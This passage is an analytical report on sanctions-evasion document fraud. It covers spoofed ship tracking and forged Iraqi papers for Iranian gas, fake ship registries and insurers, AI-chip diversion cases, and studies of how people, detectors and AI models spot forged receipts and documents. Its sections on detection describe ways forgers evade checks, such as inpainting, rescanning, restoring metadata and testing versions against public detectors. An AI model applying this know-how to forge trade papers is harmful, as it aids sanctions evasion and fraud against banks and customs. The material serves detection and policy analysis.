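### Oil and gas under another country's name

Iran exports liquefied petroleum gas despite American sanctions. Most of it goes to China, but smaller tankers take some to Bangladesh and Pakistan. Lloyd's List's *Fake AIS trails and forged Iraqi documents underpin Iranian gas exports* traces how cargoes reached Bangladesh in autumn 2024 under Iraqi papers. A tanker loaded in Iran while its tracking signal showed it at Khor al Zubair, a port in southern Iraq. The cargo manifest also named Khor al Zubair as the loading port. The tanker then delivered the gas to Bangladesh, where the importer had documents for an Iraqi purchase.

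The signal comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that international rules require on ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages. The International Group of P&I Clubs, which represents the world's main ship insurers, warns in *Sanctions Recent Deceptive Practices* that crews can switch it off or manipulate it. Switching it off leaves a gap in the ship's track that a careful checker will notice, while a false position fills the gap and can also support the papers. The manifest of one tanker, Horizon 1, gave a loading date of 24 September 2024 at Khor al Zubair, and the ship's signal put it there at about that time.

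Journalists exposed the false positions by comparing them with satellite images. On the morning of 28 October 2024, signals showed four gas tankers at two of the port's berths, but an image taken that morning showed only two. A few days later, the signal of another tanker, Alba Gas, appeared at a berth where another ship was already moored, then moved about 100 metres away. An image from 4 November showed no ship at the position Alba Gas was broadcasting.

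The International Maritime Bureau found a similar pattern in gas shipments to Pakistan, in a report quoted by Cuckney. The documents listed Iraq as the place of loading, but the tankers had not been there on the loading dates. They had switched off their tracking during that period, and their operators could not or would not reliably confirm where they had loaded. Measuring the cargo on arrival would not have exposed this, because the tankers discharged the right quantity of gas. This does not establish that the gas was Iranian, though it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the false loading port.

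It is unclear how common this is. Lloyd's List's *Origin unknown* estimated that 92 tankers and gas carriers had probably faked nearly 400 voyages to Khor al Zubair in the first five months of 2025. An earlier Lloyd's List investigation, cited by the Washington Institute, found that more than half of the gas cargoes said to be Iraqi might be Iranian. Both estimates rest on suspicious ship tracks, and a false track shows that a ship was hiding something but not what it loaded. Sometimes outsiders can't even tell whether a track is false. The Washington Institute's *What One LPG Tanker Reveals About the Reliability of AIS Data* describes the Gas Aurora, whose signal showed it calling in Iraq in December 2025 before it sailed for Pakistan. The institute could not confirm from satellite pictures whether the ship had loaded in Iraq.

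A market source told Lloyd's List that Iranian gas sold for 20% to 35% less per tonne than Iraqi gas. On a 5,000-tonne cargo that would sell for $600 a tonne as Iraqi gas, the discount would be $600,000 to $1.05 million. Sellers would have little reason to give up so much if the Iraqi papers convinced buyers, so many buyers probably know or suspect that the gas is Iranian and want the papers for customs or a bank. A more convincing forgery would do little to raise the price for buyers who already know. However, the discount range comes from one source, and some sellers may be cutting prices to win customers.

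Oil is easier to disguise because a trader can mix it. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned companies run by the Iraqi-British businessman Salim Ahmed Said. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Diverse Networks Facilitating Iranian Oil Trade* says they had sold Iranian oil as Iraqi since at least 2020. Tankers carrying Iranian oil transferred it at sea to ships carrying Iraqi oil, or unloaded it into six storage tanks at Khor al Zubair, where it was mixed with Iraqi oil. The companies then used forged documents to sell the blend to Western buyers as purely Iraqi. Two months later the United States sanctioned a second Iraqi–Iranian blending network, which officials estimated was earning Iran and its partners about $300 million a year, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Treasury Hits Iraqi-Iranian Oil Laundering Network with Sanctions*. Sanctions notices are government accusations that no court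 has tested.

The Treasury also says that Said reportedly paid millions of dollars in kickbacks to Iraqi officials for forged vouchers, and that complicit officials authenticated the blended oil. If asked, the issuing office might confirm such a voucher, just as a willing carrier might confirm a false bill of lading it had issued.

Iraq's oil minister has given a different account, saying that Iranian tankers stopped by American forces in the Gulf were using forged Iraqi documents, according to the Jerusalem Post. Tehran denied this. Iraq's government has an interest in blaming outside forgers, and the United States sanctioned its deputy oil minister in May 2026. Both accounts may be true of different cargoes. Generative AI would help an outside forger far more than someone who can bribe the issuer.

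### The ship's own papers

A tanker needs papers for itself as well as for its cargo. Every ship on an international voyage must register with a country, fly its flag, and have insurance, safety certificates and a qualified crew. Legitimate registries remove sanctioned tankers, so the tankers' owners look for substitutes.

On 4 November 2026 the United States sanctioned an India-based network accused of supplying fraudulent ship registrations. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran's Shadow Fleet*, reports that the network allegedly posed as the maritime authorities of countries including Guyana, Eswatini and Laos, often through websites that looked like official registries. One of the tankers cited in the case, the Majestic X, was flying a fraudulent Guyana flag when American forces seized it in April 2026 with Iranian oil aboard.

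The network began by registering ships legitimately for Dominica, Guyana, Eswatini and Nicaragua, according to *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an alert from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions. Those governments ended the arrangement because of corruption and other warning signs, but in several cases the network kept issuing flags long afterward. As a former official agent, it presumably already knows what the certificates look like and has little need for an image model to forge them.

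*Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (2026), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, describes more than 36 websites posing as ship registries, insurers, crew-training centres and classification societies (the bodies that certify a ship's condition). The company linked the sites to 17 vessels, most of them already under sanctions. In one group, false registries listed false classification societies as approved, and the societies' sites linked back to the registries as proof of their standing.

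Asking the issuer to verify a document works well against most forgeries, but websites that impersonate issuers weaken this check. One site impersonating Benin's maritime authority offered a tool that produced seafarers' certificates with a QR code, which linked to a copy of the certificate on the forger's own website. Another site copied a real official's email address but changed the domain from "gouv" to "guve". An inspector would have to find the authority's contact details independently, for example in the International Maritime Organization's database.

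Official approval may not settle whether a classification society is authentic. Recorded Future considers Med Lloyd likely to be inauthentic, yet Gambia's genuine maritime administration lists it as approved.

The certificate tool was an ordinary web application that put whatever the user typed into a PDF template, without using AI to draw the pages. It produced more than 30 certificates for crews tied to sanctioned ships. Hidden data in other documents named employees of Palau's ship registry, so the forgers had apparently reused that registry's real files. The files also named Oceaniek Technologies, an Indian web developer that the United States sanctioned five months later in the November action.

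The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud* (2025) reports that Norwegian investigators charged four people in a case about false insurance papers from Ro Marine, a company that claimed an address in the Norwegian Shipowners' Association building but never had an office there. Ro Marine sent clients a letter of approval supposedly from Norway's financial regulator, with the wrong seal and a fake signature. Reuters' *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway's FSA Says* (2025) says the company issued bogus insurance to dozens of ageing tankers that Russia used to get around sanctions. TradeWinds, citing other news outlets, puts the total at more than 250 ships of all kinds.

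A better forgery would only have delayed discovery, because the regulator knew whether it had approved Ro Marine. It also would not have enabled the company to pay a claim. In October 2024 the gas tanker Captain Nikolas caught fire off Bangladesh while transferring a cargo that Lloyd's List describes as suspected Iranian. Ro Marine had issued the ship's insurance certificate, but told the newspaper that the ship had no cover because its owners had not paid the premium.

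### Controlled goods for a buyer who does not exist

When export-controlled goods are diverted to a restricted country, the seller is usually honest and the deception starts with the order. A buyer in that country finds an intermediary in a country that can receive the goods legally. The intermediary places the order and signs a statement that it is the end user. The manufacturer ships the goods to the intermediary, which repacks them and sends them on. The first shipment is real, and its papers can be accurate except for the named end user.

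The U.S. Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest alleged example. Prosecutors say that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers with advanced AI chips from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. They allege that the buyer's executives and the defendants, two of whom worked for the manufacturer, prepared false records naming the buyer as the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

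The false records got the orders approved, but the manufacturer's auditors wanted to see the equipment. According to the indictment, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and put labels and serial numbers on them. They also allegedly staged replicas for an inspection by the U.S. Department of Commerce.

In another case from March 2026, the alleged smugglers did not get as far with their papers. The U.S. Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three men ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. One of them certified in writing that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million towards the order. The seller then noticed that an email thread about its compliance review included a man whose company was in China but nobody from the Thai buyer. The chip manufacturer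 could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed. A second order, for 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company, also failed.

Smugglers can also describe the end user vaguely and lie about the goods. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using shipping papers that misstated the goods and the recipients. Workers for a second defendant, who has not been convicted, allegedly replaced Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

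Trade with Russia has gone through similar intermediaries. The U.S. Justice Department's *Virginia Company Owner and Senior Employee Sentenced* concerns Eleview, a freight forwarder whose website let Russian customers order directly from American retailers. Eleview collected the packages in Virginia and sent them on through three countries in or near Russia's region, often using other forwarders. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the company's violations included false statements in export control documents, and that one route ran through a Turkish company supplying a Russian telecommunications firm. A court has sentenced the owner and a senior employee, so this case is stronger evidence than the two sets of charges from March 2026.

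A buyer who appears to be in the same country as the seller may not need an end-user statement, because a seller who believes it is filling a domestic order has no obvious reason to think about export papers. Kurdistan24's *Washington Unmasks Iranian Network Allegedly Defrauding U.S. Tech Firms* describes American accusations that an Iranian firm, Sorena, set up web domains resembling those of real American small businesses.

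### What AI adds and what it cannot supply

When officials announced these cases, they did not attribute any of the false documents to generative AI. The best evidence that sanctions evaders use it is Anthropic's account of the Moscow procurement manager, who used Claude to write to suppliers and help find intermediaries. Weaker evidence comes from Cox (2026), who reports in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* that North Koreans approached the creator of the fake-identity site OnlyFake. FATF also describes evaders using AI to create whole trading companies, with catalogues and shipping documents, but this is still a forecast.

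Sanctions evaders could plausibly use generative AI to forge trade papers, because they already do this work by hand. In the Thai case, one defendant remarked in June 2023 that a legitimate reseller had a good website, presentations and earnings reports. Another replied, "I fake these weeks ago", and said he was not going to break his back over it. A language model can now write such material in an afternoon and answer emails in the name of an employee at the supposed buyer. The absence of such an employee had made the seller suspicious. The defendants might have passed the email review with that help, but they would still have had to get past the chip manufacturer, which looked for the end user.

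For oil and gas, AI could draft a manifest, certificate of origin and invoice that all give the same loading port and date. But Horizon 1's manifest already matched its tracking signal, and a satellite picture exposed the deception. A forger can generate a fake satellite picture but cannot put it in the satellite operator's archive. According to the ICC's 2026 guide for banks, false tracking generally does not show on the face of transaction documents. A bank that reads only the documents could therefore be deceived with or without AI.

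AI may matter more for replacing false companies and ship registries once investigators expose them. Each new one needs a website, certificates and correspondence, and AI makes all three cheaper to produce. No published case involves evaders using AI for this, and some have not needed replacements. The network behind the false Eswatini registry kept issuing papers to ships carrying Iranian oil after Eswatini publicly disowned the registry.

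Payment is harder to fake. Cuckney says evaders hide a cargo's origin so that a bank that would refuse Russian oil, for instance, will finance the deal. Better papers can help, but someone still needs an account that the bank will keep open, and the bank may refuse the deal after looking into the ship or the owner. Some evaders avoid banks. The U.S. Treasury says employees of Said's oil terminal paid for Iranian oil by smuggling cash into Iran in cars and trucks, some carrying millions of dollars.

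## Spotting a forgery from the document itself

A bank clerk who receives the tap invoice as a PDF can examine the page image, look at the data inside the file, check that the figures agree, and compare the invoice with earlier ones from the same seller, all without contacting anyone. These checks can show that someone altered a document or that it did not come from its supposed issuer, but not that the issuer told the truth. An invoice that the seller inflates in its own accounting software would pass every check, and so would a false bill of lading from a willing carrier.

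### What each check looks for

| Check | Sign of forgery | What the checker needs | How a forger avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel traces | A patch whose noise or compression differs from the rest of the picture | A sharp image that nobody has compressed heavily | Using an image model that matches the surroundings, or photographing the page again |
| File structure and metadata | An unexpected font, an editing program's name, an extra revision | The original PDF | Restoring the metadata, or printing and scanning the page |
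| Arithmetic and identifiers | A total that doesn't add up, or an account or container number that differs between pages | Legible text | Calculating the figures first and reusing one set of details |
| Similarity to the issuer's files | A difference from the way the issuer normally makes its documents | Genuine files from that issuer | Copying the issuer's settings from a genuine file |

Pixel checks work because cameras and file formats process the whole picture the same way. A camera or scanner adds faint noise across the page. JPEG, the usual compressed format for photographs, divides the picture into small blocks and rounds off the detail in each. If a forger pastes in "$250,000" from another picture, the patch has different noise, and its blocks may not line up with the rest.

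Researchers often test two detectors that rely on this. TruFor, a general tool, looks for breaks in the noise pattern that a camera leaves. DocTamper, trained on altered documents, looks for disturbances in the compression and in the appearance of neighbouring letters. Inpainting weakens these clues, and Wu and colleagues point out that even the noise in the new region closely matches the surrounding area.

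Consistency checks test a document's contents rather than its appearance. One rule might require the quantity times the unit price to equal the line amount, and another might reject a loading date that falls before the order date. Writing such rules by hand for each type of document is slow. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes using language models to write them as program code. The researchers trained the models on the code of a document-checking system, then on its existing rules, and tested the new rules on forgeries outside the training data. A clerk can read a rule and see why a document failed it, whereas a pixel detector usually gives only a score or a shaded area of the image.

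### What people notice

Ren and colleagues paid three freelance loan professionals $25 or $30 each to review AI-edited bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. Each reviewer received one applicant's files without being told that they had been altered. The reviewers marked every file as clear, suspicious or lacking information, and explained why. The researchers then compared each explanation with the original file to see whether the reviewer had noticed something the edit had changed.

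The reviewers called 115 of 132 files clear. In 14 judgements (10.6%), they gave a reason that the researchers could trace to the edits, always a mismatched identifying number. In nine, an account number differed between two parts of the same statement. In three, taxpayer numbers differed between forms, and in two, a balance letter no longer matched the account it described.

Reviewers reported 9 of 23 contradictions within a single file, but only 5 of 78 between files. This is a bad sign for trade documents, where a forger's mistakes are often mismatches between papers from different firms. However, staff who check documents under a letter of credit would probably do better, because they compare them deliberately.

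None of the reviewers' suspicions about appearance was right. Transactions on seven savings statements looked cropped or edited to them because of shaded bands that the genuine statements also had. They also questioned a zero balance on an account that really was empty. No reviewer mentioned the real holder's name, which the AI agents had left in the bookmarks of some pay stubs.

The study cannot give a general detection rate because it had only three reviewers, each with a different package. It included no genuine files, so it does not show how often the reviewers would have wrongly suspected an honest applicant. One reviewer also corrected 18 labels from suspicious to clear after reporting a mistake in the results.

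In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed each of 136 members of the public ten real and ten AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit as evidence in civil disputes, such as damaged goods, delivered parcels and receipts. Participants knew that some might be AI-generated. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 64.8% of the time.

They did worst on real receipts and lists, calling 51.3% of them synthetic. They missed only 29.1% of the fake ones, the third-lowest miss rate among the ten categories, but much of that success came from suspecting receipts in general. An importer whose genuine invoice is suspected in the same way has to prove that it is real.

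Taking longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the hardest pictures.

Another study suggests that people wrongly suspect genuine receipts less often. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the realism of their 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones from 1 to 5. If a rating of 3 or below counts as "fake", the raters caught 77.0% of the AI receipts and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the real ones. They were judging visual quality, typically in 14 seconds, and were not asked directly whether a receipt was fake, which may explain much of the difference from the 51.3% in the evidence study.

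People spotted newer forgeries that change a single field about as often as they would by guessing. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports on a successor to Wu and colleagues' benchmark, with more than 3,000 receipts and forms in which GPT-Image-2 had changed details such as totals and dates. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

### Detecting changed pixels

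Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as an AUC. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine document, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

Wu and colleagues ran TruFor and DocTamper on 812 of their inpainted receipts and forms and 812 genuine ones. TruFor had an AUC of 0.751, compared with the 0.96 its developers reported on a standard set of altered photographs. DocTamper's AUC was 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its developers' own test documents. DocTamper was also almost useless for finding the altered field, as the overlap between the area it marked and the area the forger had changed averaged 2%, compared with 71% on its developers' test documents.

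The result depended on which tool the forger used. TruFor's AUC was 0.778 on edits made with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.521 on those made with Ideogram, which supplied only 85 test images. On the GPT-Image-2 successor, ChannelNews reports 0.599 for TruFor and 0.585 for DocTamper. DocTamper had never done much better than guessing, and TruFor had now lost most of its remaining advantage.

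In these comparisons, the new images differ from the old ones both in how the forger altered them and in what they show. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, separated the two by using the same AI models to generate a synthetic version of each of 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes. They tested six detectors of AI-generated images on both groups, and the average AUC was about seven points lower on documents (on a scale of 100).

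When each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real images, the best one, DDA, caught 59% of the AI-generated documents and 73% of the AI-generated scenes. Its detection rate on documents ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on the image model and how much of the original picture the model redrew. Overall, DDA missed about two in five AI-generated documents at this threshold, despite a seemingly good AUC of 0.87.

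Generated documents seem harder to detect than generated scenes because they are mostly blank paper. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, but in documents the traces of generation cluster around the text. When Fu and colleagues tested 25 sections of each image, the scores varied more from section to section for documents than for scenes. One detector caught 43% of fakes in areas without text and 53% in areas with a moderate amount of text. Training detectors on documents narrowed the gap without closing it. Bills of lading are often dense with small print, so wholly generated ones might be easier to detect than receipts, although nobody appears to have tested this.

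A detector may also find the right area and still not flag it. Detectors that look for edits give every pixel a score from 0 to 1, and by convention treat anything above 0.5 as altered. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them, without further training, on eight collections of forged documents and other images containing text. Many gave the altered pixels higher scores than the rest, but the scores were all far below 0.5.

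On one set of receipts, a detector called FFDN had a pixel-level AUC of 0.904 but an F1 of 0.043. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector marks most of the altered pixels and few others. FFDN's F1 was probably low because its developers had set the threshold for pictures with 10–30% of their pixels altered, while these documents had between 0.27% and 4.17% altered.

A user can lower a detector's threshold. By resetting it with ten sample images from the same collection, the researchers raised one detector's F1 from 0.104 to 0.255, and with 200 samples it reached 0.319. Where resetting helped, the best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.15. But it made some other detectors worse, and an F1 of 0.319 is still poor. A bank would also need forged samples that resemble the ones it receives, and it has no samples of the forgeries it missed.

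Training a detector on one type of document helps little with others. The DocTamper detector had an F1 of 0.914 on test images of the kind it was trained on and 0.045 on a collection of altered receipts. Most of the forgeries in these collections were made with conventional editing, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors catch AI edits.

The obvious remedy is to train detectors on AI forgeries. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, using nearly 800,000 forged images of receipts, signs, documents and other text. Their detector had to classify each image as real, partly edited or wholly generated, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

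The detector was 93.2% accurate on forgeries from the AI models it had trained on and 80.8% accurate on forgeries from other models. On forgeries that people had made by hand with commercial apps, including the scanning app CamScanner, accuracy fell to 61.7%. Its F1 score for finding the altered text fell from 83.6 to 12.3 out of 100. The researchers think that the apps use private image models and then process the pictures in ways that hide the traces. A forger working on a phone would probably use an app like these.

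Ordinary handling of a file can also remove the traces that detectors rely on. *A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026) tested how well five detectors spot images made by GPT-Image-2, using 8,602 images that included receipts and tables. Detectors that worked on one type of image often failed on another, and JPEG compression badly weakened even the best conventional one. Email systems, scanners and messaging apps may compress a picture of a bill of lading.

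Anyone can download several of these detectors, so a forger can test a document before sending it. If a detector catches 59% of forgeries and each new version has an independent chance of escaping, a forger who makes five versions has a 93% chance that at least one passes. In practice the chances may not be independent, because versions from one image model share the same faults.

### Letting an AI model read the page

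A general AI model that can read images can check a document's arithmetic as well as its appearance. Zhang and colleagues asked five such models whether each receipt was AI-generated, and told them to consider its appearance, its arithmetic and facts such as the address. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the real receipts. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 80.7% and wrongly flagged 2.3%. Grok 4 missed only one fake because it called nearly every receipt fake, including 90.3% of the real ones. Llama 4 Scout erred the other way and caught only 11.4%.

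Arithmetic errors exposed most of the fakes. Claude flagged items that did not add up to the subtotal in 97.2% of the AI-generated receipts, and Gemini did so in 85.9%. A receipt whose items add up to $24.74 but whose subtotal is $24.99 looks normal, so raters judging by appearance did worse than Claude. These percentages are not precise error counts because the models also misread figures. Using software to extract the numbers and add them up would be cheaper and more reliable.

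The researchers estimated how detection would change if forgers corrected the arithmetic, by ignoring detections that relied only on arithmetic errors. Claude's F1, measured here over whole receipts, fell from 0.975 to 0.918, and Gemini's fell from 0.890 to 0.840. The researchers consider this resilient, but Gemini's score fell below the 0.862 that comes from calling every receipt fake, since three-quarters of them were. Many of the remaining clues were also careless mistakes, such as placeholder addresses, which a forger could correct too.

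Arithmetic is even less help against the false prices that launderers use, because an invoice for 5,000 taps at $50 each still adds up.

AI models did badly when there were no wrong sums to find. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether anyone had altered a number in their inpainted documents, and its AUC was 0.509, no better than guessing. Many of the edits changed a telephone number or an address, so checking the arithmetic could not reveal them. ChannelNews reports that GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own forgeries as genuine, and did worse when given more detailed instructions.

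Unlike the public, the four models that Tan and colleagues tested never called any of the 200 real photographs synthetic, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest image model to detect. The best model judged 90% of the receipts and lists correctly, compared with 61% for people. The models' mistakes also differed from people's, so having a person and a model both check a document could catch more forgeries. Adding a second model would help less, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

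Both image models and the models that read images have improved since these tests. It is not clear which side has gained more.

### Comparing a file with the issuer's own

*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* compares sick-leave certificates from French online doctors' services with the issuer's genuine files. If every genuine file from one service uses the fonts Courier and Helvetica, lists the same program as its producer and has no modification date, the software stores those facts as the issuer's fingerprint.

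The software then gives each difference a score out of 100, based on how hard it is to explain innocently. An unfamiliar font scores 65, and the name of a known editing program scores 85. The overall score is usually 90% of the highest single score. A file with only an unfamiliar font therefore gets 58.5, which sends it to a human reviewer. A file that names an editing program gets 76.5, which the software labels a falsification. The reviewer sees the value the software found next to the value it expected.

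The researchers tested 60 genuine certificates and forged each one in six ways. The software flagged all 300 forgeries made with the five simpler methods and none of the genuine files. It missed all 60 made with the sixth, in which the forger changed the date using a font already on the page, rewrote the file and restored the original metadata. Detection depended on comparing each file with a fingerprint of genuine files. When the researchers ran the same checks with general rules instead, every file, genuine or forged, scored 49.5.

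The 300 detections are closer to ten successful tests, because the researchers generated all the certificates themselves, imitating just two issuers, and every forgery made by the same method got the same verdict. The experiment included only 60 genuine files, so the true rate of false alarms could be almost 5%, even if those files were independent. In real use, if an issuer updated its software, every genuine file it then produced might raise an alarm until someone updated the fingerprint.

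AI agents that edit PDFs may resemble the forger the software missed more than the ones it caught. The agents in the loan study kept the issuer's fonts, so a font check would probably find nothing. A metadata check might still catch them, and a program could have read the names in the bookmarks that the reviewers did not mention.

Fingerprints could work for documents from large shipping lines, which produce many bills of lading with the same software. A bank that handles hundreds of a carrier's bills already has genuine files to learn from. But Cuckney notes that bills of lading have no uniform standard, and a bank may see a small forwarder's house bill only once. A bank also can't fingerprint a scan, because it contains the scanner's data instead of the issuer's.

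### When nearly every document is genuine

A detector that looks accurate in an experiment can be nearly useless in a bank. In most of these tests, about half or more of the items were forged, whereas a bank's files are mostly genuine.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 are forged, and checks them with a detector like DDA. The detector catches 59% of the forgeries and flags 5% of the genuine documents, which produces 59 correct alerts and 495 false ones. About one alert in nine is correct, and 41 forgeries get through. If each alert takes half an hour to resolve, staff spend 277 hours on them, nearly 250 of those on genuine documents.

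The figure of 100 forgeries is only an assumption, like the 1% in the trade finance estimates. If there were ten, the bank would get about six correct alerts and 500 false ones, or one correct alert in 86. Honest customers would face late payments and extra requests for paperwork as a result.

The table applies the same calculation to other results, again with 100 forgeries in 10,000 documents. It does not rank the detectors, because each study used different forgeries.

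| Check | Forgeries caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on receipts (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.7% | 2.3% | 81 | 228 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on receipts (Zhang and colleagues) | 97.2% | 7.0% | 97 | 693 | 12% |
| DDA on photographed documents (Fu and colleagues) | 59.4% | 5.0% | 59 | 495 | 11% |
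| People rating receipts (Zhang and colleagues) | 77.0% | 12.0% | 77 | 1,188 | 6% |
| People judging receipts and lists (Tan and colleagues) | 70.9% | 51.3% | 71 | 5,079 | 1% |

A detector's false-positive rate, the share of genuine documents it wrongly flags, matters more here than the share of forgeries it catches. Claude caught more fakes than Gemini, but Gemini's alerts were twice as likely to be correct. DDA's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% for half of its alerts to be correct. To be reasonably confident that a detector's rate is that low, a bank would need to test it on around 500 genuine documents with no false alerts. Zhang and colleagues' study included only 300 real receipts.

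A bank could instead act only when two detectors agree. If their errors were independent, two detectors like DDA would agree on 35 correct alerts and 25 false ones. That is a much better ratio, but the bank would miss 65 forgeries instead of 41. If the detectors look for the same traces, their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the improvement would be smaller.

Detectors are more useful on documents that are already suspect. Suppose the bank first picks out 500 documents because the customer is new or the route is odd, and 50 of them are forged. The same detector then raises about 30 correct alerts and 23 false ones. Staff could also use a weak detector's alerts to decide which carriers to call first, rather than as grounds to refuse payment.

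Simple rules may produce fewer false alerts. A container number with a wrong check digit, for example, is nearly always a forgery or a typing error. Other mismatches are more ambiguous. In their loan study, Ren and colleagues point out that honest applicants may have several accounts or a new address, and that different documents may hide different digits of the same number. Trading companies likewise abbreviate their names, ship in instalments and correct invoices. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often consistency checks would flag genuine documents.

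### The missing tests on trade papers

There appears to be no published test of how well people or software spot AI-forged bills of lading, packing lists or certificates of origin. The existing experiments use receipts, forms, bank statements and photographs. DocTamper's training images include invoices, but people or ordinary software altered them, and they came without other shipping papers to compare them with.

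Trade documents could be easier or harder to check than receipts. A full set has more places for contradictions than a single receipt, and professional examiners check it. But stamps, handwriting and repeated scanning may confuse a detector trained on clean images. The tests of pixel detectors mostly use academic software, so commercial products could perform better, though sellers would need to publish their false-positive rates on real trade documents to show it.

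Ren's job at Scam.ai also matters here because Ren co-wrote the loan study, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the receipt study and *DOCFORGE-BENCH*. None of the four studies tests Scam.ai's products, so they don't show that buying those products would help.

Other groups have found similar weaknesses. Fu and colleagues include researchers from Baidu, and Qu and colleagues include researchers from Ant Group. Both companies may have their own uses for detection software. Tan and colleagues, who work at universities in Montreal, got equally discouraging results for the strongest image models.

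Some researchers have worked on real trade documents, though not on AI forgeries. One team trained a neural network to help customs officers verify the handwritten signatures on certificates of origin, and it outperformed more conventional models. Such a tool could expose a badly imitated signature, but it would not help with a genuine certificate on which the forger had changed only the date.

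## Checking documents against trade, shipping and payment records

A forger can make an invoice that passes every test of fonts, pixels and arithmetic, but usually can't change the records that other people keep. Customs holds earlier declarations for similar goods, shipping lines know which containers they carried, and banks know who paid whom. Comparing a document with these records can also expose a false price on a genuine invoice, which tests for forgery can't detect.

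AI helps forgers most when the records used to check documents are public, because an AI agent can look up a real voyage or a normal price and write documents that match.

### Is the price normal?

Suppose customs has twelve recent declarations for brass taps, at $14, $16, $17, $18, $19, $20, $20, $21, $22, $24, $26 and $30 each. One common method takes the middle half of the prices, $17.50 to $23, and extends that range on either side by one and a half times its width of $5.50. The normal range is therefore $9.25 to $31.25, and an invoice for 5,000 taps at $50 each is an obvious outlier.

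Suppose the same tariff code also covers designer taps, and customs has four more declarations at $45, $55, $60 and $80. The middle half of prices now runs from $18.50 to $37.50, the upper limit rises to $66, and the $50 tap looks normal. Customs could use narrower categories, but the importer writes the description and can call a plain tap a designer one.

Even a good price range only limits how much money a launderer can move per shipment. A launderer who stays inside the first range by invoicing $20 taps at $31 moves $55,000 per shipment, so moving $150,000 takes three shipments instead of one, which costs more and gives officials more chances to notice something. But if the launderer declares enough taps at $31, those prices become part of the data that customs uses to judge the next shipment.

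AI-generated documents help a launderer answer questions after an alert, but they do not change the price range that the shipment is checked against. If someone asks why the taps cost $50, the launderer can send a catalogue, a supplier's quotation and photographs of a designer tap that does not exist.

Price checks also work badly when market prices are changing. Trade Treasury Payments' *Shipping data is becoming harder to trust* warns that volatile oil and gas prices make over- and under-invoicing much harder to detect, since an odd price may have been set in an earlier contract.

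Investigators can also test a company's figures as a group. In many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the share starting with the digit d is about log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so 30.1% start with 1 and 4.6% with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and people who invent figures often spread the first digits too evenly to match it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) develops such tests with EU customs in mind, where importers understate values to save duty.

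Checking first digits against Benford's law is a weak test against launderers. If a company multiplies all its honest prices by 2.5, the first digits still fit, because Benford's law holds whatever the unit of measurement. A forger can also use software to invent figures that fit it.

### Comparing two countries' records

The usual calculation for mirror statistics is

gap = M − (1 + f)X

where X is the value of exports that the selling country recorded, M is the value of imports that the buying country recorded, and f is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the export value. The adjustment is necessary because most countries leave international freight out of their export figures and include it in their import figures.

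Suppose one country records $100 million of tap exports to another, which records $112 million of tap imports from the first. If freight and insurance add 10% to the export value, the unexplained gap is $2 million. At 6% it is $6 million, and at 15% it is minus $3 million. Actual freight costs depend on the goods, the route and the year, so using the same percentage for all trade creates gaps even when both countries' records are accurate.

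Timing also causes mismatches between export and import records. Taps that leave in December and arrive in January count as exports in one year and imports in the next. These mismatches mostly even out when trade is steady, but not when it is growing or shrinking quickly.

Re-exports can distort the figures further. If $15 million of taps travel through Singapore, the seller's country may record Singapore as the destination, while the buyer's country records the seller's country as the origin. The buyer's country then appears to import $15 million more from the seller's country than that country exported to it, and the opposite gap appears in the seller's trade with Singapore.

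National trade totals are poor evidence against any particular company. Two customs services could get better evidence by exchanging their records of individual shipments. If the exporter declared $100,000 and the importer declared $250,000 for the same container, timing and freight costs are unlikely to explain the difference. But a launderer can defeat this comparison without AI by using the same false invoice in both countries.

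### Following the ship and the container

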